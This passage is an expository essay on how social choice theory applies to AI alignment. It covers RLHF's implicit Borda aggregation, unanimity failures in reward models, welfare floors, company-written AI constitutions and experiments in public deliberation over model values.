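Mishra's own example doesn't produce a conflict either. Two raters, here called Rosa and Sam, compare three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it isn't (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). From best to worst, Rosa ranks them 3, 1, 2, and Sam ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra gives Sam the final say between 2 and 3 and between 1 and 3. The result is 2, 3, 1, which is Sam's ranking. It also respects unanimity, since the two agree only that 3 is better than 1.

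We can repair the example by giving Rosa the final say between 1 and 2 and Sam the final say between 2 and 3. Rosa puts 1 above 2, Sam puts 2 above 3, and both prefer 3 to 1, which makes a cycle. But it is hard to see why Rosa should have the final say over whether a model tells everyone that a party is fascist, since that isn't a private matter like the colour of her walls. If the model says it only to her, the matter may be private, but then the model can say something else to Sam, and the developer doesn't have to combine their rankings. Sen's conflict would arise if Sam also cared what the model told Rosa in private. Some raters surely do care, and a developer could avoid the conflict by ignoring those preferences, as most of us would ignore Prude's.

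Libert and colleagues use unanimity more modestly, to test whether a model avoids an option when another option is better for every stakeholder and permitted by every relevant authority. The authority condition would handle the case of Prude and Lewd, because Prude has authority over his own reading and doesn't want to read the book. A model that passed this test would still have to decide most contested questions in some other way.

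### How RLHF differs from an election

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, question how directly theorems about voting apply to RLHF. In an election there are a few fixed candidates, every voter can rank them all, and the aim is to pick a winner. In RLHF there are endless possible answers, and each rater compares only a few of them. The raters may not represent the public, and there is no guarantee about which raters will judge which answers. Training also has to produce a scoring function that works for answers nobody has rated.

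Developers usually fit these scores with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, the formula gives the probability that a rater will prefer a to b:

P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

The example of the nine people shows what this does to a cycle. Seven of them prefer A to B, so the odds are 7 to 2, or 3.5. Six prefer B to C, so the odds are 6 to 3, or 2. Under the formula, the odds for A over C must be the product of the two, which is 7, so about 88% of people should prefer A to C. Only four of the nine do, or 44%. No set of scores can match all three comparisons, so the developer gets the scores that come closest. Those scores give an ordinary ranking that doesn't show the cycle, and the developer may never learn that five of the nine preferred C to A.

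Arrow's problem therefore remains. A scoring function always produces a ranking, so if it depends only on how raters rank the answers, and must work for any rankings they might have, it must break one of his other conditions. The voting rule implicit in the training method determines which one. Most of the differences that Dai and Fleisig list also make the developer's task harder, because she knows less about what people want than an election official does.

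Still, Dai and Fleisig are right to call it naive to conclude from Arrow's theorem that the public can't have a direct say. They point out that the conditions we should want depend on what we are deciding, and they rewrite some of them for RLHF. In their version of unanimity, if everyone in the population prefers one answer to another by more than a certain margin, its score should be higher by more than that margin. The condition has to hold even for answers that no rater has seen and people who never rated anything. It is demanding, but a developer could at least check it on a sample, which is more useful than knowing that no perfect rule exists.

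They also distinguish preferences that a developer can personalise from judgements that must affect all users. A model can explain a maths problem to one student with a diagram and to another with algebra, so users don't need to vote on a single method. How it discusses a conspiracy theory is different, because the people the theory accuses may want a say in what the model tells its believers.

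## Whether the designer of a procedure can be neutral

A developer who doesn't want to impose her own values on a model's users might train it to follow everybody's values instead. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, argues that she would still have to make value judgements of her own. Before an AI system can follow society's values, somebody must answer three questions:

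- Standing: whose values count?
- Measurement: how do we find out what those values are?
- Aggregation: how do we combine them?

Each question has several plausible answers. Elections and markets both respond to what people want, but an election gives every voter one vote, while a market gives more influence to people with more money. Baum concludes that nothing is simply "society's values", because the result depends on how we answer the three questions.

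The developer can't leave the answers to society either, because she must decide whom to ask before she can learn what society thinks about standing. Baum calls this circular and reports that another researcher, Prasad, has named it the "democratic imposition problem".

Swiss history shows the circularity of using a vote to decide who has standing to vote. In 1959 Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections, and in 1971 they voted in favour by a similar margin. Asking "the Swiss" could not have settled the matter, because the dispute was about which Swiss people should have a say. The men of one canton, Appenzell Innerrhoden, kept refusing women a cantonal vote until a federal court overruled them in 1990.

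AI developers face the same question when they recruit raters. Conitzer and colleagues write that researchers have often hired raters through online platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. They suggest instead choosing a representative sample, or letting the people a system affects elect representatives. Even then, somebody has to speak for small children and animals, and somebody has to decide whom the system affects.

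Baum also points out that people can change society's values on purpose. If an AI system followed the values of everyone alive, one faction could make it follow only theirs by killing everybody else. A designer could try to exclude changes that come from murder or disinformation, but philosophy classes change people's values too, and Baum thinks this is good. The designer therefore needs a standard for telling good influences from bad ones, and can't take it from the combined values that it is supposed to protect.

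### Voting on the voting rule

It is tempting to let people vote on the aggregation rule as well. Suppose the nine people who share an AI assistant try this. With their original rankings, plurality voting leads to a verdict on abortion, a runoff leads to declining, and the Borda count leads to setting out both sides. If they know this and care only about the result, they will rank the rules just as they rank the results:

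| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Plurality | Borda | Runoff |
| 3 | Runoff | Borda | Plurality |
| 2 | Borda | Runoff | Plurality |

These rankings have the same pattern as the original ones, so the counts come out the same way. Plurality wins under plurality voting, the runoff wins under a runoff, and Borda wins under the Borda count, so the vote doesn't settle which rule to use. The voters could vote on how to hold that vote, but the same thing would happen again.

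Checking whether a rule chooses itself doesn't help these nine people decide which rule to trust, because all three rules pass that test. In general, the test is too strict. The economist Semih Koray proved in 2000 that among rules that treat all options alike and respect unanimity, only a dictatorship chooses itself whatever people prefer and whatever the rival rules are.

The regress is less of a problem when people don't know which rule will suit them. A new club can adopt majority voting at its first meeting, before the members know what they will quarrel about, so they can judge the rule on its merits. Buchanan and Tullock's argument relies on this kind of ignorance. A developer who has already collected her raters' answers can work out what each rule would produce, so she would do better to choose the rule before collecting them.

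A designer may also have less to choose when there are only two options. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one person who changes her mind break a tie. A designer who accepts those three conditions must therefore use majority rule. But someone still has to decide who can vote and whether to limit the options to two.

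### When a choice of rule imposes values

The regress proves that somebody must make a choice before any vote can take place, but not that anyone rejects that choice. If all nine people think compromise matters more than first choices, a designer who picks the Borda count has made a value-laden choice but imposed it on nobody. The seven who miss their first choice have lost by a standard they share. But if one of the four thinks the Borda count rewards options that few people love, the designer has imposed a standard he rejects. We can't tell by logic which situation we are in, because that depends on what the nine believe about rules.

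A designer can also be neutral in a weaker sense, even if her choice of rule affects the result. She can refuse to let the answer she likes determine which rule she picks, and she can check how much the result depends on her choice. With the nine's actual rankings, it depends almost entirely on her choice. But if eight of them had ranked the same option first, plurality, the runoff and the Borda count would all have chosen it, and nobody could fairly say that the answer came from the designer.

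Checking whether a result holds under every voting rule doesn't work well for deciding who has standing to take part. A result that passes may still change completely once the people the designer left out are included. Those people may never learn that the procedure took place, whereas participants who disagree about the Borda count can at least object to it during the process.

### The voting rule inside RLHF

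Developers who train models with RLHF also have to choose an aggregation rule, but they may not notice they are choosing one. Training adjusts a scoring function to reduce its "loss", a number that measures how badly the scores fit the raters' comparisons. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe the loss formula as an implicit aggregation rule and warn that developers often adopt such rules without examining the values in them.

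In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that if a developer uses the usual Bradley–Terry formula to fit one set of scores to comparisons with "hidden context", the scores rank the answers by Borda count. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the scoring function, such as the rater's identity, since developers usually pool everyone's comparisons anonymously.

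When the scores fit as well as possible, the number of wins the formula predicts for each answer equals the number it actually gets. An answer's predicted wins rise with its score, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score. If every pair of answers comes up equally often, ranking answers by total wins is the same as ranking them by Borda count. In the nine people's cycle, a verdict has the highest Borda count, so a model trained towards the highest score would give a verdict, although most of the nine would rather it declined.

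The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a scoring function that can give each answer any score. In practice the developer decides which pairs to show. Suppose she shows the nine people one pair, a verdict and declining, more than four times as often as each of the others. Declining then gets the highest score even though nobody has changed their mind, so a seemingly minor choice about data collection has determined how the assistant talks about abortion.

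Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps pupils apply to American universities. Most of its users come from rich families and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay for college. Suppose 80 pupils in 100 would gain 1 point of welfare each from seeing something else, while the other 20 would gain 20 points each from learning about the grant. If each pupil compared the two answers, 80 would prefer the one without the grant and 20 the one with it, but mentioning the grant would produce five times as much welfare, 400 points against 80.

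A better formula can't always correct this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average welfare from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison doesn't record how much each rater cares. They also warn that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Raters also have a reason to misreport. Someone who wants one answer to win can rank its strongest rival below answers she thinks are terrible.

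Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much welfare a training method can lose in this way. They take the ratio of the best average welfare a model could provide to the average welfare the method delivers in the worst case. In the Pell Grant example, leaving the grant out would give a ratio of 5. A high worst-case ratio doesn't show that ordinary training usually does this badly. The measure also assumes that different people's welfare can be added up, so a developer who uses it to choose a method has already sided with Harsanyi against Arrow.

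Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. An ordinary scoring function trained on all the data gave the harmful answer a higher score than the safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Judging each answer by the bottom of its estimated range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68% to 66%.

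Judging answers by their lowest scores is good for safety, but it gives something close to a veto to whoever likes an answer least. Most people would accept that for instructions on making a bomb. On abortion, every answer will score badly with somebody, and a developer who applies the same rule there has chosen caution over what most people want.

### How a score can go against everyone

The Borda count at least respects unanimity. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF can violate unanimity when its scoring function is too simple to give every answer the score that fits best. The paper studied linear functions, which score each answer by adding up its features with fixed weights.

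Suppose two-thirds of the raters like answers to be detailed and warm. The rest dislike detail and don't care about warmth. They all compare three answers, and later the model produces a fourth that nobody has rated:

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | How much two-thirds like it (detail + warmth) | How much the rest like it (minus detail) | Learned score (0.47 × detail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 | 2 | 6 | −4 | 1.9 |
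| Medium | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 1.4 |
| Brief | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.9 |
| Kind (unrated) | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0.5 |

Two-thirds of the raters prefer the full answer to the medium one, and two-thirds prefer the medium one to the brief one, so the best-fitting scores have equal gaps between them. The three answers rate 4, 3 and 2 for detail, which already gives equal gaps, and any weight on warmth would make the gaps unequal. Warmth therefore gets a weight of zero, although most raters like it and nobody minds it. This makes the kind answer score lower than the brief one, even though every rater would prefer the kind one.

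Ge and colleagues proved that such failures can occur even when every rater has compared every pair, so having people rate the fourth answer too may not prevent them. The failures affect a broad family of loss formulas. The researchers also designed a rule that still produces linear scores, never goes against a unanimous preference, and follows the majority on every pair whenever some linear score can.

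Researchers have since looked for remedies that need less change to ordinary training. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on how much scores can differ. When raters disagree, training penalizes large differences in score, because some raters will prefer the lower-scored answer. The fitted function then has larger differences mainly on the comparisons that are most common or that involve the largest gaps between answers, and it may get a small unanimous preference wrong. They also show that more complicated functions don't necessarily help, since unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width.

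They had more success changing the data. For linear scores, and under some further assumptions, training respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and the distance between the two answers is the same in every pair. Real data won't look like that, but a developer could collect or reweight comparisons to come closer. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead proposes a new algorithm, which violated unanimity and majority preferences less often than the standard linear method on both artificial and real data.

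Large groups of raters are rarely unanimous, so this failure may not matter much in ordinary RLHF. Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters more for a model trained on a few written principles. If we treat helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as three voters, they will often agree, and it would be strange to reward an answer that does worse on all three. This failure also doesn't fit the claim that every account of the common good favours some people's values over others', because when a score goes against everyone, the developer has overridden all the raters without favouring any of them.

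### Who gains and who loses

A developer who knows what each person wants must still decide what to aim for. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues compared several aims in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026), using people's real choices about kidney transplants, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. They estimated each person's preferences, assuming a weighted sum of features could represent them. Then they calculated how much better or worse off each person would be under each aim than if the model picked between answers at random.

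The data on chatbot answers came from 2,387 people. Some of them did worse than random choice when the model maximised total welfare, some did under ordinary RLHF, and some did under a "random dictatorship", in which the model answers each question as a randomly chosen person would.

Wojtowicz and colleagues could prevent these losses by setting a floor below which nobody's welfare may fall. Suppose one way of answering gives 90 people 2 points each and takes 5 points from each of 10 others, for a total of 130. Another gives the 90 people 1 point each and leaves the 10 where they were, for a total of 90. A developer who maximises the total picks the first way, while one who lets nobody fall below zero picks the second. The second developer would make the same choice without a floor if she counted each of the 10 people twice. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model, a floor on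 welfare is always equivalent to giving extra weight to the people it protects. In the chatbot data, stricter floors lowered average welfare, mainly because protecting a small number of people with unusual preferences greatly reduced the welfare of others.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also found that ordinary RLHF behaves, on average, as if the model answered each question by picking one of the raters and copying that person's choice. If raters answer without random errors, nobody gains by misreporting. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that a rater may gain by misreporting to lower a rival answer's score, but they consider a model that always gives the highest-scoring answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that sometimes gives the lower-scoring answer, with a probability that depends on the gap between the scores. So even the decision about how closely a model should follow its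 scores changes whose preferences prevail and whether raters can gain by misreporting.

Wojtowicz and colleagues admit that choosing weights and floors concentrates power in whoever chooses them. They reply that anonymous RLHF already sets the weights through the choice of raters, and harms some people more than others. That is a good reason to make these choices openly, but Wojtowicz and colleagues don't settle who should make them.

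### Keeping the raters' disagreements

Developers make similar choices when they turn several people's ratings of one answer into a single label. If three of five raters call an answer harmless, a majority vote records it as harmless, as if all five had agreed. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested what happens when the label preserves the disagreement. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged answers for toxicity, helpfulness, stereotypes and other qualities. The researchers trained several models on the ratings in different ways.

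Preserving disagreement reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than majority voting did. If majority voting had lowered a toxicity score by 10 points, preserving disagreement would have lowered it by about 15. Five-point rating scales reduced toxicity by about 22% more than a choice between two labels did.

The ratings also varied with who gave them. Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated answers 27.9% higher on emotional awareness than liberals did. A developer who recruits mostly men will therefore probably get a different model from one who recruits mostly women, even if both follow the same instructions.

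Preserving disagreement is not a neutral choice. The researchers measured success partly by toxicity, and someone who thinks models are already too timid may see a further reduction in toxicity as a loss. The experiment does show that majority voting has no special claim to be the default, because it throws away information about the minority that, in this case, affected how the models behaved.

### Constitutions that companies write

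With an AI constitution, a developer states the values instead of leaving them implicit in thousands of ratings, but somebody still has to write the constitution. Conitzer and colleagues note that the Anthropic researchers who introduced the method in 2022 said they had chosen their principles in a "fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its model Claude. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) describes it as a 79-page document that explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, in the hope that a model trained on reasons will handle new situations better than one trained on a list of rules. Anthropic's instructions take priority over those of businesses that build products with Claude, whose instructions take priority over those of users. Anthropic justifies its position on the grounds that existing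 laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, not by claiming special wisdom. It also wants Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request.

OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, has a similar order of priority. In the 2025 version, OpenAI justified the rules as ways to empower users and developers, prevent serious harm, and protect the company from legal and reputational damage. OpenAI was candid to include the last aim, since a rule that protects a company's reputation needn't be good for everyone else.

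A company has a sensible reason to control what its product does, because people will blame the company if the product harms them. But that doesn't give everyone the product affects a reason to accept the company's values, and Abiri thinks they often have none. He grants that the people who wrote Anthropic's constitution were serious and open about their intentions, but he objects that this openness doesn't mean the people affected have authorised the values. Tenants can read the house rules their landlord pins to the door and still have had no part in making them.

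Abiri adds that the constitution's thoroughness may do harm by making questions look settled when the public should still be debating them. He also objects that it covers Anthropic's general-access models but not some specialised ones, including models for military use. When Anthropic refused in February 2026 to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, the limits came from its contract. He thinks legislatures and treaties should decide such matters, however courageous a particular chief executive may be. Finally, he complains that Anthropic tried drafting a constitution with members of the public in 2023 but made no use of the experience.

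*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) compares AI companies to social media platforms. Meta set up an Oversight Board, which works rather like a court and publishes reasons for its decisions on what people may post. Abiri thinks the board can make moderation less arbitrary but can't justify Meta having so much power over public speech. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that those in power hold it rightfully. That is different from having sufficient reason to accept a decision, because people can trust a company that has misled them or distrust one that has treated them well. A survey of public trust would therefore help with Abiri's question, but it couldn't settle whether the trust was justified.

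### What developers can say in reply

Developers can point out that a written constitution is still better than what it replaced. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a set of principles much more easily than the choices of anonymous crowdworkers. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers RLHF, but it doesn't answer Abiri, who wants the public to be able to change the principles as well as read them.

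They can also say that nobody has to use their models. A reader who dislikes a newspaper's editorial line can buy another paper, and few of us think the editor needs a mandate from voters. The comparison has some force when a user is only asking for advice. It is weaker if a handful of companies supply nearly everyone, and weaker still for people who never chose the model, such as a job applicant who loses out to someone who used it to forge a reference.

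The most difficult reply is that there may be no suitable public to authorise a model. People use Claude in dozens of countries. If Anthropic let a representative sample of Americans write the constitution, it would have a better answer to its American critics, but a user in Jakarta might reasonably prefer a careful company to a foreign electorate. Abiri calls this problem the "political community deficit". It is a reason to doubt that one vote could authorise a model for everyone, but it does not show that companies should decide what a national parliament could decide for its own citizens.

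### Letting the public write the rules

Abiri proposes Public Constitutional AI, in which citizens help draft the documents that developers use in training. More generally, he wants institutions that people already recognise to make the most important rules, in terms that people can follow. He also wants people affected by the rules to have an impartial way to challenge them.

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed plan for models that a country builds for its own use, with Denmark as the example. Citizens would repeatedly propose, test and revise the text, and a deliberative body would mark every provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves a matter open until the context is known, such as which country's law applies. For a contested provision, the text presents the minority's version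 beside the majority's, gives them equal standing and records who supported each.

The body would call a provision contested only if the disagreement survives informed discussion, divides groups and not just individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. The same people would draft both versions, so that the minority's version isn't badly written. If the same group is repeatedly in the minority, the record will show it, much as a series of election results showed the problem in Northern Ireland.

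This might reduce how often a constitution imposes values, because the model could show users both versions or let them choose. But Beltoft and colleagues treat commitments based on human rights as settled from the start. Before the discussion begins, the designers have already decided against people who dispute a particular right, though that may well be the right decision.

Beltoft and colleagues also simulated their process on a computer. The constitution stayed stable when half of the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, provided that well-intentioned people held three-quarters of the seats in the deliberative body. The result depends heavily on that condition, and somebody has to find a way to fill the seats with such people.

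*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes involving the public well beyond the constitution. People could also help decide whether to build a system at all, which data to collect, how to label it and what the training should aim for. Different groups may deserve different weights at different stages, and the paper argues that people should settle these weights democratically too, perhaps through a council with expert advisers. But somebody would have to choose the council, which raises the nine people's problem again.

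Beltoft and colleagues accept that no procedure can authorise its own beginning, a point they take from the political theorist Jon Elster. They ask designers to be honest about who they are, who gave them their mandate and whom they answer to. In practice, the chain of authorisation usually ends at an institution that people already accept for other reasons. If the Danish parliament appointed the deliberative body, most Danes would probably regard the appointment as binding, even those who had voted for the opposition. Parliament would still have to decide whether to give a say to a Polish nurse who lives in Aarhus and uses the model every day but can't vote in parliamentary elections.

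## How much agreement people reach when they are asked

Whether a procedure imposes values depends partly on how many people reject the standards behind it, and one way to find out is to ask. Researchers and AI companies have done so several times since 2023, and they usually report a good deal of agreement. Reported agreement can arise because people already agreed, because they changed their minds along the way, or because the organisers dropped the questions that divided them.

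Suppose a council asks ten residents whether to make the high street car-free, and six say yes. After an evening's discussion, three of the other four change their minds, so the council announces that nine in ten agree. It could instead have asked whether streets should be safe for children and got nine out of ten. The announcement would be true in both cases, but in the second the council would have learned nothing more about whether residents want a car-free high street.

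### A constitution by a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public to help write an AI constitution. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not race (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data.

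Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 starting statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant, which left 275.

Deciding what was irrelevant took some judgement. The organisers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution couldn't give the model a way to do so. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but a model that can send emails could report its user, and people may well disagree about whether it should.

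To choose among the remaining statements, the organisers sorted participants by how they had voted. This gave two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it, and called the result group-aware consensus (GAC):

GAC = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

Two invented statements show how this differs from an ordinary vote, if group A has 65% of the voters:

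| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone together | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |
| Statement 2 | 99% | 60% | 85% | 0.59 |

The two statements are about equally popular, but the cut-off was about 0.723, so only the first would enter the constitution. No statement could get in unless at least about 72% of each group agreed with it. This protects the smaller group much better than a majority vote would, but it doesn't protect individuals, since the developer trains the model to follow statement 1 even though one person in seven doesn't agree with it.

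The organisers arrived at 0.723 by matching the length of Anthropic's own constitution, not by judging how much agreement was enough. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they went down the list of statements until they also had 95. They wanted constitutions of similar length so that their training method would work on both. If Anthropic's had been longer, the public's version would have included more divisive statements.

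Still, most statements weren't very divisive. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed. The median was 0.25, the score if 87.5% agreed and 12.5% disagreed. Since participants only voted and didn't debate, this is decent evidence that they agreed already. But it is easy to agree that an AI should be respectful. Other starting statements, such as that the AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first, were more contentious. If either group had opposed that statement, it would have been left out even if most participants favoured it.

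Leaving out a divisive statement doesn't stop users from asking about the subject, and the model's response will then depend on training that the public had no part in. The same is true when two popular principles conflict. Huang and colleagues included each principle on its own merits and left the trade-offs to the model.

### How the public's model behaved

Huang and colleagues then trained two otherwise identical models, one on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's. About half the ideas appeared in both constitutions, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on making the model accessible, for instance to people with disabilities. A larger share of its principles also described what the model should do rather than what it should avoid.

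The models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). People who chatted with both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public's model showed less bias on all nine kinds of social bias tested, with a comparatively large drop for disability.

Huang and colleagues also compared each model's answers to opinion surveys with the answers of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. Surprisingly, the public's model matched every group less well, by two to three percentage points, even though a roughly representative sample of Americans had helped to write its rules. They think this is because the model refused more often to give an opinion, probably as a result of the principles about impartiality.

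People who disagree about gun control can still agree that a chatbot should not express a view on it, much as the friends in the restaurant example could accept a vote without liking the same food. This agreement suggests that a model that reproduces the spread of opinion in a population, as distributional pluralism recommends, may not be what that population wants.

The public's model gave fuller answers to questions that depended on evidence. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the scientific consensus is that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

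The main weakness of the experiment is that Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and testing AI constitutions, noted that nobody had yet studied how closely such a model follows any particular principle. The experiment's sample was also small and entirely American.

These models are from the generation of Claude Instant 1.2, which Anthropic replaced long ago. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had taken one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. Abiri's complaint that the company made no use of the experience is therefore a little unfair, although one principle is a small result from a thousand people's votes.

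### Agreement that people reach by moving

Participants on Polis never had to respond to one another's reasons. When people deliberate, they may change their minds, and organisers can measure agreement before and after.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator built at Google DeepMind. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would come to agree if they debated under ideal conditions. A total of 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments, mostly in groups of about five. A typical round lasted 15 minutes:

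1. Each member privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many possible statements for the whole group, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system picked the best drafts by holding an election with the predicted rankings.
3. The members ranked these drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
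4. The system revised the statement in response, and the members ranked the new versions.

In 75 groups, a human mediator also wrote a statement, and members preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The mediators were participants rather than professionals. The researchers had trained them for the task and offered them a bonus for each winning statement.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by asking members which side they were on, before and after, and taking the gap between the two sides in percentage points. In a group of five with nobody neutral, a 3–2 split gives a gap of 20 and a 4–1 split a gap of 60. The average gap grew by about eight points. That amounts to about one person switching sides for every five groups, since one switch can widen the gap by 40 points.

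People's views moved closer together, but not by much. In the first of three main samples, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, so most groups were still divided. Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and hadn't changed in 60%.

The mediation seems to have mattered. The researchers had another 372 people read and rate each other's opinions without any group statement, and agreement in those groups didn't increase.

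### What happened to minorities

Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the machine's statements only reflected the majority's opinions. They used software to place each opinion and each group statement on a line between the two sides of a question. On average, 29% of a group's members were in the minority, and the first statements gave their opinions the same weight. In the statements revised after criticism, that weight rose to 36%, so the minority's criticisms moved the statements towards their side, though the statements still leaned towards the majority.

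The members themselves tended to move towards the majority instead. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. That is fine if the majority is right, as it was about the dirty well in the example of Rousseau's weaver. But the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so a group could also converge on a mistake.

The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people, whom they chose to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. All the groups discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. On five of the questions, opinion across the groups moved in a consistent direction:

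| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strongest for the first two. The change on asylum shows that the process didn't only strengthen views that were already popular, because well under half of participants supported that position at the start. Views on Brexit did not change on average. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements from the machine had caused the changes.

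A member can endorse a group statement because it reports the disagreement fairly, so these results do not necessarily show that people can agree on policy once someone helps them talk. Tessler and colleagues accept that this can happen, and describe such cases as a form of "settled disagreement". For example, everyone may approve a statement that most of the group want to lower the voting age and some worry about teenagers' maturity, but their approval does not settle who can vote. A member who still objected could criticise the statement and rank it low, but could not veto it.

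The organisers also vetted the questions to reduce the risk of offensive comments, so some of the angriest disputes may never have come up. The assembly had no expert witnesses, unlike most citizens' assemblies.

The machine ran on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022. The researchers found that it did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that they had given instructions but not trained for the task. Both models are now out of date, so the findings about people will probably last longer than the comparison between models. A later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, notes that people have speculated a lot about such tools but tested them relatively little.

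### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Deliberation can help even when people don't come to agree. In 2013 the political scientists Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested whether discussion brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked, which would make majority cycles less likely. They used data from Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads briefing papers, discusses the issue in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. The organisers don't ask participants to reach a consensus.

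List and colleagues measured the largest proportion of people whose rankings are single-peaked along the same line. For the nine people who share an AI assistant, that proportion is 100% with their original rankings, because everyone's preferences fit a line running from verdict to both sides to decline. After three people turn against setting out both sides, only six fit that line. Seven fit a line with the verdict in the middle, so the proportion falls to 7/9, or about 78%.

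Across the polls, this share tended to rise after deliberation. It rose more among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively and on issues that had received little public attention. Substantive agreement didn't generally increase, so the rise didn't come only from people coming to want the same thing. Those who disagreed mostly went on disagreeing, but they were more likely to see the options as lying along the same line.

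That finding eases the worry that majority votes are meaningless, but it does less to ease the worry about imposing values, because a vote without a cycle still has losers. The effect was also weaker on the most prominent issues, where people may need it most.

### Asking which values are wiser

In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman asked a representative sample of 500 Americans how a model should respond to three deliberately divisive questions, including a woman's request for advice about abortion, the issue that divides the nine people. They used a chatbot to find out what each participant thought the model should pay attention to, rather than which answer the participant preferred. One person might want it to help the woman understand her own feelings, while another might want it to remind her of her faith.

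Participants then considered pairs of these values and judged whether someone who moved from one to the other had become wiser. The researchers combined the judgements into a "moral graph", a map with arrows from less wise values to wiser ones. A developer could train a model on the values that the arrows lead to. In the abortion case, values from women who had sought such advice often ranked highest, although the researchers had not set up their software to treat these women as experts.

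This is a bit like Mill's test, in which people who know two pleasures judge between them, except that everyone judges and experience counts only if others recognise it. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if others didn't judge their value the wisest.

These figures are impressive for such a divisive subject, but most of the agreement they measure is about the process. A woman who thinks abortion kills a child can call the graph fair and still believe that a model which follows it gives terrible advice. The graph includes her value, but other values guide the answer. Participants also had to accept that one value can be wiser than another in a given situation, which some people reject. The method does not rule out a majority cycle among the values.

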